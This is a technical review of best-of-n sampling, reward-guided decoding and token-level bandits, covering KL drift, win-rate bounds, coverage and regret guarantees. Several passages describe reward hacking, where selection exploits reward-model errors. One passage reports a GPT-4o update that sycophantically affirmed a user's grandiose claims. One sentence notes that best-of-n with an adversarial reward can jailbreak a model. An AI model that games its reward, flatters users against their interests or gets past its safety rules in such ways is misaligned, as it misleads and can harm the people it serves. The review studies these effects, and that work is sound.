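# Best-of-n sampling, reward-guided decoding and token-level bandits: sample cost and guarantees

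## Background: choosing better answers from a model that is not retrained

Inference-time alignment is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The usual alternative is more training, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers collect human judgements of a model's answers and adjust the weights to make well-judged answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying current systems. However, RLHF takes a lot of computing and labelling, and it scales poorly if every user is to have an assistant fitted to their own tastes. Inference-time methods instead use extra computation while the model is answering.

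*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) groups existing methods by where they intervene. Some work on whole answers. The simplest of these, best-of-n sampling, generates several answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Other methods adjust the probability of each next word as the model writes the answer. A more recent method, which Shin, Yang and colleagues proposed in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025), also builds the answer piece by piece, but it starts without a scoring model and has to learn what users like from their ratings.

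### The reference model and the reward model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of size V. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until a special end token appears or the answer reaches the maximum length of L tokens. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product:

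π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.3. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, so no method can check them all.

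The frozen model that supplies these probabilities is the reference model, written π_ref. A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to answers, so π_ref is a policy. Sampling from π_ref and discarding some of the answers gives a different policy, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

To choose among answers, a method needs some way of telling good from bad. A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers typically build one by taking a language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a score, and training it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The standard recipe, as Lambert sets it out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

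P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A gap of 1 between two answers' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 5 to every score would not change them.

A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, and errors can come from the human data or from how the model fits that data. Lambert therefore calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". *Lecture 8*, from the course based on his *RLHF Book*, warns that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex (A over B, B over C, C over A). Preferences also have many dimensions, such as helpfulness and honesty, which the reward model reduces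 to one score. Even then, the model may be unable to represent the preferences in its data, or may learn chance patterns in the sample.

Selecting on the score makes these errors matter more, because a method that searches for high scores will also find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Selecting answers that score well only because of such errors is called reward hacking. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens whose repetition happens to raise the score. He distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which performance on the same measure is worse on new data than on training data. With reward hacking, the score rises even on new prompts, but it no longer tracks the goal. In a well-known case from training, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o left it so eager to agree that it affirmed a user who claimed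 to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in comparison tests had preferred the new version.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses r* for the true reward, which the designer never observes, and a separate symbol for the reward model that stands in for it. The true reward can be objective, such as whether a proof passes a checker or a program passes its tests.

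### Reward against drift

If the score cannot be trusted completely, pushing it as high as possible is a bad plan. Most alignment methods, whether they retrain the model or not, aim at a compromise, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as a single objective. For a given prompt, find the policy π that maximises

expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

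The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Beirami and colleagues want it small because a policy close to the reference model largely keeps that model's other abilities. Another reason to keep it small is that developers commonly fit reward models to answers from the reference model, and a good average fit on those answers is little evidence of accuracy on answers that π_ref almost never gives.

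The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The policy π_β multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by Z, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities sum to one. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_β, so no other policy does as well. Computing Z directly is infeasible because it requires summing over 10⁹⁴ possible answers, so practical methods approach π_β in different ways.

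Beirami and colleagues use a toy case that makes the quantities concrete. A model can give two answers, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1, and π_ref gives each half the time. Set β = 0.5. The solution multiplies the good answer's weight by exp(2), about 7.4, and so returns it 88% of the time. Compare that with doing nothing and with always returning the good answer:

| Policy | Chance of the good answer | KL divergence | Win rate | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
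|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solution for β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Always the good answer | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Always returning the good answer earns the most reward, but with this penalty on drift it scores lower than the milder policy. With a smaller β, the solution returns the good answer more often, and at β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

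The win rate in the table is the probability that an answer from the policy beats a fresh answer from a comparison model, here π_ref, with ties counting half. A perfect policy reaches only 0.75 because the reference model also produces the good answer half the time, which results in a tie. The win rate also depends on the judge. If the judge is the same reward model that selected the answers, the win rate can rise while people like the answers less, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing whose preferences it is based on.

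### Learning from ratings: the bandit problem

So far, a reward model has been available from the start. If the only information comes from users' reactions, one at a time and only to the answer they saw, choosing answers becomes a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines the basic version with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, an algorithm picks one arm and observes a noisy reward for that arm only. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) gathers more than a hundred papers that combine bandit methods with language models, including work on choosing prompts and tools.

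Suppose a help desk has three stock replies to a question that 1,000 users will ask. Users give a thumbs-up to reply A 70% of the time, to B 60% and to C 40%, but the help desk does not know these rates. Sending A every time would get 700 thumbs-up on average. Each time the help desk sends B instead, it loses 0.1 thumbs-up on average, and each time it sends C, it loses 0.3.

Always sending the reply with the best record so far can fail badly. If the first user to see A dislikes it and the first to see B approves, A's average is zero and B's never falls to zero again, so the help desk never returns to A, the best reply. It has to explore, which means sometimes sending a reply that looks inferior in order to learn more about it, and each time it may miss a thumbs-up. Using what it already knows is called exploitation, and bandit algorithms divide the rounds between exploration and exploitation.

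Explore-then-commit, which Slivkins calls Explore-first, tries each arm N times, then plays the arm with the best average for the remaining rounds. With N = 10, the help desk loses only 4 thumbs-up in expectation while exploring, but it has about a 35% chance of committing to the wrong reply, and committing to B would lose another 97 in expectation over the remaining 970 rounds. With N = 50, the expected loss during exploration rises to 20 and the chance of a wrong choice drops to about 15%. More exploration would lower the risk further, but at some point it would lose more thumbs-up than it saves. In general, the loss during exploration grows in proportion to N, while the estimates improve much more slowly. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of N ratings lies within √(2 log T / N) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴, so halving the margin of error takes four times as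 many tries.

Explore-then-commit fixes its schedule in advance and keeps giving C its share of tries however badly C is doing. Optimism is a more adaptive principle: treat each arm as if it were as good as the evidence still allows, and pick the one that looks best on that assumption. The algorithm UCB1 does this with an upper confidence bound. After trying each arm once, it picks in every round the arm with the largest value of

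average reward so far + √(2 log T / number of times tried)

Suppose that after 550 rounds A has an average of 0.70 from 350 tries, B 0.60 from 150 and C 0.40 from 50. The upper bounds are about 0.90 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.93 for C, so the algorithm picks C next, even though C has the lowest average. Five more tries at the same average would bring C's bound down to 0.90 as well. An arm's bound can be high because its rewards are good or because it has too little data, and both are reasons to try it. Exploration therefore concentrates on arms that might still turn out best, and most of the rounds go to A without a preset schedule.

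Bandit methods are hard to apply to language models because there are so many arms. If every possible answer is an arm, UCB1 cannot finish its first pass, in which it tries each arm once. A bandit method for text needs some assumption under which the rating of one answer can be used to estimate the ratings of others, and much of the theory of token selection concerns what that assumption should be.

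### Two kinds of regret, four kinds of cost

Regret measures how much a method loses compared with some better alternative, but the word covers two different quantities in this literature. Huang and colleagues study per-prompt regret. Fix one prompt x and a comparator policy π*, meaning some better policy that one would like to match. With J for expected true reward and π̂ for the policy that the method produces, the regret is

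J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x)

Other papers measure the shortfall in win rate instead. The reward model is given and fixed. The method may query it on many candidate answers before the user sees anything, but it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so if its regret is 0.05 on one kind of prompt, it will still be 0.05 on the thousandth prompt of that kind.

Cumulative regret, the usual measure for bandits, adds up the shortfall over all T rounds:

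sum over t = 1, …, T of (expected reward of the best choice in round t − expected reward of the choice made)

At the help desk, sending B throughout gives a cumulative regret of 100. Shin and colleagues use this measure for language models in their token-level bandit, with the best possible answer in each round as the benchmark. A per-prompt guarantee may instead compare a method with a fairly modest policy. The bandit algorithm also learns from round to round, so it matters how fast cumulative regret grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

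Costs need the same care, because "sample" can mean a generated answer in one paper and a user's rating in another. Four units cover the methods:

- Answers generated: the number n of complete answers that a method draws for one prompt.
- Tokens processed, which also captures the work on long answers and on partial answers that a method abandons.
- Evaluations. Mostly these are calls to a reward model. The bandit of Shin and colleagues may instead call an embedding function, which turns a query and a piece of text into a list of numbers from which the algorithm estimates utility.
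- Rounds of human feedback, each of which means showing an answer to a person and recording the reaction.

Drawing 16 answers of 200 tokens each and scoring every answer requires 3,200 generated tokens, 16 evaluations and no new human feedback. A decoder that scores 50 candidate tokens at each of 200 positions generates only one answer but makes 10,000 evaluations. These counts exclude the human comparisons used to train the reward model, which are collected once and reused for every later prompt. A bandit that learns from scratch collects human feedback as it runs, so its early users receive answers chosen while it is still learning.

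## Best-of-n sampling: procedure, drift from the model and win rate

Best-of-n sampling draws n complete answers to a prompt independently from π_ref, scores each one with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring answer. Because the draws are independent, they can run in parallel. The method only requires the ability to sample from π_ref, not access to its weights or token probabilities. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which answer is returned.

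*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) cites a 2005 paper by Charniak and Johnson as an early example of choosing among candidate outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n with n up to 2,048, mainly to test automatic measures of summary quality, since people should also like the summaries that a good measure ranks highest. Selecting with ROUGE, a standard word-overlap score, produced worse summaries than selecting with a reward model, and quality began to fall at a smaller n.

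In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same reward model, they preferred the new model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. One explanation Nakano and colleagues offer is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight.

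### The distribution of the returned answer

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns each answer. All possible answers are ranked from worst to best by score, with any fixed rule for breaking ties. They are then laid out in that order along the interval from 0 to 1, each on a stretch as long as its probability under π_ref. Drawing an answer from π_ref is the same as picking a uniformly random point in the interval and taking the answer whose stretch contains it. Better answers lie further to the right, so best-of-n returns the answer whose stretch contains the rightmost of n random points.

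Write F(y) for the probability that a draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. These are the right and left ends of y's stretch. The rightmost point lies at or below some value τ only if all n points do, which has probability τⁿ. The probability that it lands inside y's stretch is therefore

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In a simple example, a model gives a bad answer with probability 0.3, a middling one with probability 0.6 and a good one with probability 0.1. With n = 4, best-of-n sampling returns the bad answer with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. It returns the middling one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, about 65%, and the good one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. Four draws almost eliminate the bad answer and more than triple the chance of the good one, but the middling answer is still the most likely.

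Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the same distribution as a product:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = π_ref(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × C(y)

The factor F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ shrinks the probability of poor answers exponentially as n grows. C(y) accounts for the chance of drawing the same answer more than once. It lies between 1 and n, and is close to n for a good but improbable answer. Since F(y) is at most 1 and C(y) is at most n, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under π_ref. The KL divergence from π_ref is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so it cannot exceed log n.

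### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

For years, papers quoted a more precise figure:

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Stiennon and colleagues stated in a footnote that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and Beirami and colleagues list several later papers that did the same. The formula is correct if every answer has negligible probability. The ratio of new to old probability is then n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the probability that a sample from the original model scores no higher than y, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over returned answers gives the formula. Real models give some answers non-negligible probability, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then only an upper bound.

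On the line of answers, the rightmost of n points tends to fall towards the upper end of whichever stretch contains it, and the formula includes this tilt in the drift. But every point in a stretch stands for the same text, so the tilt doesn't change what the user sees. The formula therefore overstates the drift, and it does so by more when the stretches are longer.

In the two-answer example from the background, where π_ref gives a bad and a good answer half the time each, best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true KL divergence is

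log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At n = 4 this is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true value approaches log 2, about 0.69, and never exceeds it, because the policy can at most return the good answer every time.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from π_ref are identical, which is at most δ, the probability of the model's most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1. For example, if n = 16 and δ is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005. Long, open-ended answers easily keep n²δ this small, but short factual ones often do not. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high even when n was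 about 20.

Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore overestimated best-of-n's drift and made the method look worse than it is. Stiennon and colleagues had found that, at equal average reward, a model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original than best-of-n had, and correcting the estimate can only widen that gap.

For cases where the formula fails, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and ε, the probability that π_ref gives to the answer that best-of-n returned:

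d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε]

The estimator assumes that the returned answer is the best one possible. If the model draws that answer with probability ε, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the second term is its exact contribution to the KL divergence. The first term covers all worse answers and assumes, as the old formula does, that each has infinitesimal probability. When ε is tiny, the estimate is almost the same as the old formula, and when ε is much larger than 1/n, it levels off near log(1/ε). In the two-answer example with n = 4, it gives 0.50, which is much closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's value.

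If ε is the probability of the best answer, d(ε) is provably an upper bound on the true divergence. In practice the best answer is unknown, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned answer instead. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is still an upper bound. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it. A single estimate can be noisy, especially when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some batches of n draws.

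Though loose, the formula limits drift in advance for any prompt and any reward model, and it depends only on n. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has to estimate the KL divergence from samples while optimizing against that estimate. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out that training can exploit errors in the estimate. They also found large changes in answer length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect, so readers may notice a difference even when the KL divergence is small.

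### Win rate, as judged by the reward model

The win rate of best-of-n against π_ref is at most n/(n + 1). Best-of-n chooses among n answers drawn from π_ref, and its opponent is one more draw. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate of best-of-n. For large n, it levels off at 1 − ε/2, where ε is the probability that π_ref gives to the best answer, because the opponent then ties with probability ε and a tie counts as half a win.

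| n | KL divergence at most | Win rate at most | True KL, two-answer example | True win rate, two-answer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.992 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The ceiling on the win rate rises fastest at the start. It goes from 50% with one draw to 80% with four, but going from 16 draws to 128, eight times as many, raises it by only about five percentage points. The actual win rate can rise by more than that if it starts well below the ceiling. For example, if 5% of answers are good and the reward model gives one score to all good answers and a lower score to all bad ones, the win rate is about 75% with 16 draws and 97% with 128.

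These win rates are calculated from the reward model's scores, and the derivation holds even if those scores are unrelated to answer quality. If a reward model gave every answer an arbitrary number, best-of-16 would still have a win rate of about 94% by those scores, but people would prefer the selected answers only half the time. The gap was also large in the WebGPT results, where human judges preferred the selected answers 68% of the time for n = 64, compared with a ceiling of 98.5% under the reward model.

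Errors in the reward model may not explain all of that gap, because people also disagree with one another. In one set of comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers agreed on which summary was better only about 69% of the time. Even a perfect model of average taste would fall well short of 98.5% with judges like these. A larger n can also make the answers worse when the reward model is imperfect.

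### The cost of rare answers

Best-of-n can only return something that it has drawn. If π_ref gives a good answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01, the chance of finding the answer is only 15% with 16 draws and 72% with 128. Reaching 95% takes 299 draws. The rule of thumb for 95% is about 3/p draws, so an answer that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The same calculation works if p is the combined probability of all acceptable answers, such as every correct proof of a theorem. A better reward model does not help here, because it can only select a good answer if the reference model has produced one. Theorists call the probability that π_ref gives to a better policy's answers its coverage, and much of the theory of best-of-n depends on it.

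Beirami and colleagues find that the effect of drawing more samples can come in abrupt steps. In one of their constructed cases, a model has five possible answers and gives the best one a probability of 0.0001. The KL divergence from the model levels off early, when best-of-n has found the best of the common answers, and rises again only at around 10,000 draws, when the rare best answer starts to appear. Someone who saw the flat curve at n = 100 might easily conclude that more sampling was pointless.

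An alternative is to keep drawing until an answer's score passes a threshold. If 1% of answers pass, this takes 100 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues call the method rewind-and-repeat and show that it usually needs fewer draws than best-of-n to reach a given reward but drifts further from the model. It can win 80% of the time by accepting any answer in the top 40%, which takes 2.5 draws on average and gives a KL divergence of 0.92. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate with four draws and a divergence of 0.64. Rewind-and-repeat also needs a suitable threshold, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

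Beirami and colleagues warn that attackers can also use best-of-n, with an adversarial reward, to jailbreak a model (get it to break its safety rules). If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, 299 tries will probably produce one.

### Near-optimal trade-offs and their conditions

Best-of-n often comes close to the best possible balance between reward and drift from the model, although it does not explicitly optimize that balance. How close it comes depends on whether the goal is a high win rate or a high average reward.

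The win rate of a policy is the average of F(y) over its answers, so the best policy at a given KL divergence has the same form as the solution π_β from the background, with F(y) in place of the reward. Gui and colleagues found that the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of this optimum at equal KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy would win about 67.6%. Their proof assumes continuous rewards, so that ties and repeated answers never occur. The three-answer example above violates that assumption, but Beirami and colleagues found that the two policies' trade-off curves were still very close.

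Sessa and colleagues show that, setting aside repeated draws, best-of-n is exactly the solution π_β for a reward of log F(y) and a penalty of β = 1/(n − 1). Because of the logarithm, moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises this reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. Best-of-n therefore puts more weight on avoiding terrible answers than on finding superb ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this makes it less prone to reward hacking than ordinary RLHF.

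Someone who cares about the size of the reward, and not just the ranking, wants π_β with the original reward instead. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-n approaches this policy as answers get longer, under two strong assumptions. The model must choose each token independently of the others, and the reward must be a sum of per-token rewards. The number of draws must also grow exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ) for an answer of m tokens and a KL budget of δ per token. For 200 tokens and a budget of 0.1 per token, that means about 485 million answers. The theorem shows only that the divergence *per token* between the two policies goes to zero, so the total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than the length.

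In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) drop the assumption that tokens are independent, which describes language poorly. They let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and let the reward be a sum over adjacent contexts. The same limit holds, with the same exponential number of draws. They also show that, for a single output drawn from a continuous range, the two policies are identical only if the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log F(y), the same reward that Sessa and colleagues had found.

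Small experiments are more encouraging than these theorems. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence could be much larger but stayed below 0.5.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a bound for finite n that requires neither independent tokens nor additive rewards. If rewards lie between −M and M, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy with a KL budget of log n is at most a constant divided by √n. However, the constant contains exp(2M/β), and a larger budget requires a smaller β, so the bound can become useless as n grows. Mroueh also points out that bounded rewards are unrealistic, since a typical reward model ends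 in a layer that can output any number. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) lists bounded rewards among the conditions for best-of-n to approach the optimum.

Another of Mroueh's results limits every method, not just best-of-n. Suppose that extreme scores under π_ref are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then no policy can raise the average reward by more than

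σ × √(2 × KL divergence)

With σ = 1, the limit on the gain from best-of-16 is 1.92, and the gain is about 1.77 if the scores follow a bell curve. For best-of-128 the limit is 2.78, so sampling eight times as many answers raises it by less than half. A better algorithm cannot exceed this limit, but the gain can exceed it if the rewards have heavier tails.

The number of samples a method needs also depends on whether the goal is win rate or expected reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for regret in win rate but suboptimal for regret in expected reward.

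### Moving the cost into training

Best-of-n requires n draws for every prompt. Distillation does the extra computation in advance, by training a model to imitate the distribution π⁽ⁿ⁾ so that a single draw is enough. Because this produces new weights, it is no longer an inference-time method, and changing n or the reward model means training again.

The obvious approach is to generate n answers to each of many prompts and train on the best ones. Gui and colleagues tried this with eight answers per prompt from the small model Pythia-2.8b and saw only marginal improvement. Their method, BoNBoN, uses the worst answers too, training the model to widen the log-probability gap between the best and worst answers by a specific amount. In theory, this amount is (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18 for n = 8. BoNBoN also trains on the best answers, which stops the model from widening the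 gap by making both answers less likely. It achieved high win rates with little change in answer length, while competing methods with similar win rates nearly doubled the length. The win rates came from an existing reward model, so they do not show that people would prefer BoNBoN's answers.

Sessa and colleagues avoid large values of n during training. Their algorithm, BOND, trains a model to imitate best-of-2 sampling, then repeats the step from the improved model. Taking the best of two draws from a best-of-2 policy gives the same distribution as best-of-4, so ten rounds, if each worked perfectly, would reach the best-of-1,024 distribution without taking 1,024 draws per prompt. They warn that too large an n eventually over-optimizes the reward, and distillation does not remove that problem.

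Whether to train or to sample also depends on the task. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare fine-tuning on good answers with training a reward model for best-of-n, using bit strings as a simple stand-in for text. If the learner can represent the true pattern, fine-tuning's error depends more favourably on answer length than best-of-n's does. When this assumption fails, which method does better depends on how it fails.

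## What best-of-n guarantees when the reward model is imperfect

A larger n can only improve the reward model's score for the chosen answer, but true quality often rises at first and then falls, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy, then optimized answers against the proxy and scored the results with the gold-standard model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then declined. Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern as best-of-n, but moved further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, before reaching the same point.

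In mathematics the true reward can be measured directly, because a final answer is right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with OASST, a small reward model from 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A better reward model can prevent the decline. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n on GSM8K with n = 8,192 and the small model Phi-3-Mini. Compared with a single draw, selecting with OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while selecting with ARMO-RM, a reward model about five times larger, raised it by 13.1%.

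### When more samples hurt

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the decline with a single curve. For one prompt, rank the possible answers by score, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at position u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ moves towards the top of the ranking. With n = 5, about 5% of the weight lies on the top 1% of scores, and with n = 64 almost half of it does. More samples can therefore lower quality only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease confined to the top 1% has little effect until n is fairly large. Gui, Shao and colleagues also prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under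 which true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. Under those conditions, true reward can only rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

Which pattern occurs depends on the reward model's errors, especially how common large ones are. Suppose that true rewards are bounded and each score is the true reward plus independent noise. If the noise is Gaussian, more samples always help. If it follows a Laplace distribution, which has more large errors, quality levels off above the average of π_ref. With still heavier tails, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-n eventually does no better than a random draw. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n can do worse than a random draw, even with Gaussian noise.

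On real data, Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using pools of 32 answers per prompt. Only one pairing showed answer quality clearly rising and then falling as n grew, with a peak at n = 2. In three others, every n above 1 made the answers worse, and one of those reward models had 340 billion parameters. All four pairings were for coding tasks.

Best-of-n can also improve results on average while making them worse on some tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a simulator that scores a robot's candidate actions. Over 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. In one group of tasks, which they chose because the effect was strong there, safe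 completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75.

### Coverage and reward error

Any guarantee for best-of-n with an imperfect reward model requires limits on the model's error and on how much the target behavior differs from that of π_ref. Huang and colleagues study this problem in their sample-and-evaluate framework. For a single prompt, an algorithm can draw answers from π_ref and has access to each answer's reward-model score and its probability under π_ref, but not to the true reward r*. The framework measures sample use by n, the number of answers drawn.

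They measure the reward model's error by its mean squared error on ordinary answers:

ε² = average of (r(y) − r*(y))² over answers y drawn from π_ref

The distance to the comparator policy π* is the coverage coefficient:

C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π*

A larger C means worse coverage. If π* equals π_ref, C is 1. If π_ref answers a question correctly 10% of the time and π* is π_ref restricted to its correct answers, then π* makes each of those answers ten times as likely, so C is 10.

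The two quantities combine through the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The average size of the reward model's error on the comparator's answers satisfies

average of |r(y) − r*(y)| under π* ≤ √(Cε²)

A reward model that is accurate on typical answers can therefore be off by as much as √(Cε²) on the better answers we hope to find. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any limit on C of 16 or more (as long as some policy has a C that high), there is a problem on which the algorithm's regret in expected reward is at least ¼√(Cε²), however many answers it draws. This is a worst-case result, so an algorithm may do much better on a particular prompt.

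### The guarantee for expected reward

For rewards between 0 and R, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(nε²)

provided that n is at least some constant times C log(R/ε).

The first term accounts for drawing too few samples, since a small batch may contain nothing as good as the comparator's answers. The second accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under π_ref, so its coverage coefficient is at most n, and the inequality above limits the reward model's average error on best-of-n's answers to √(nε²).

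Raising n shrinks one term and increases the other. They balance when n is about (RC log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the bound is then of order (RCε² log(R/ε))^(1/3). As an example, take C = 10, ε = 0.05 and R = 1, and set all the unspecified constants to 1:

| n | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 71 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

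The two terms are equal at about n = 71, where each is 0.42, and the simplified formula also gives 0.42. The lower bound on any algorithm's regret, √(Cε²), is 0.16, or 0.04 with the proven factor of ¼, though strictly this bound holds only for C ≥ 16. The two terms sum to 0.84, which is a very weak guarantee, since a single draw already has a regret of 0.9 if 10% of the answers are correct. The example is therefore more useful for showing the shape of the trade-off than for predicting performance.

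As the reward model improves, the simplified bound for best-of-n shrinks by a smaller factor than the floor does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3) and the floor to ε. If ε drops from 0.05 to 0.01, the bound falls from 0.42 to 0.17, while the floor falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

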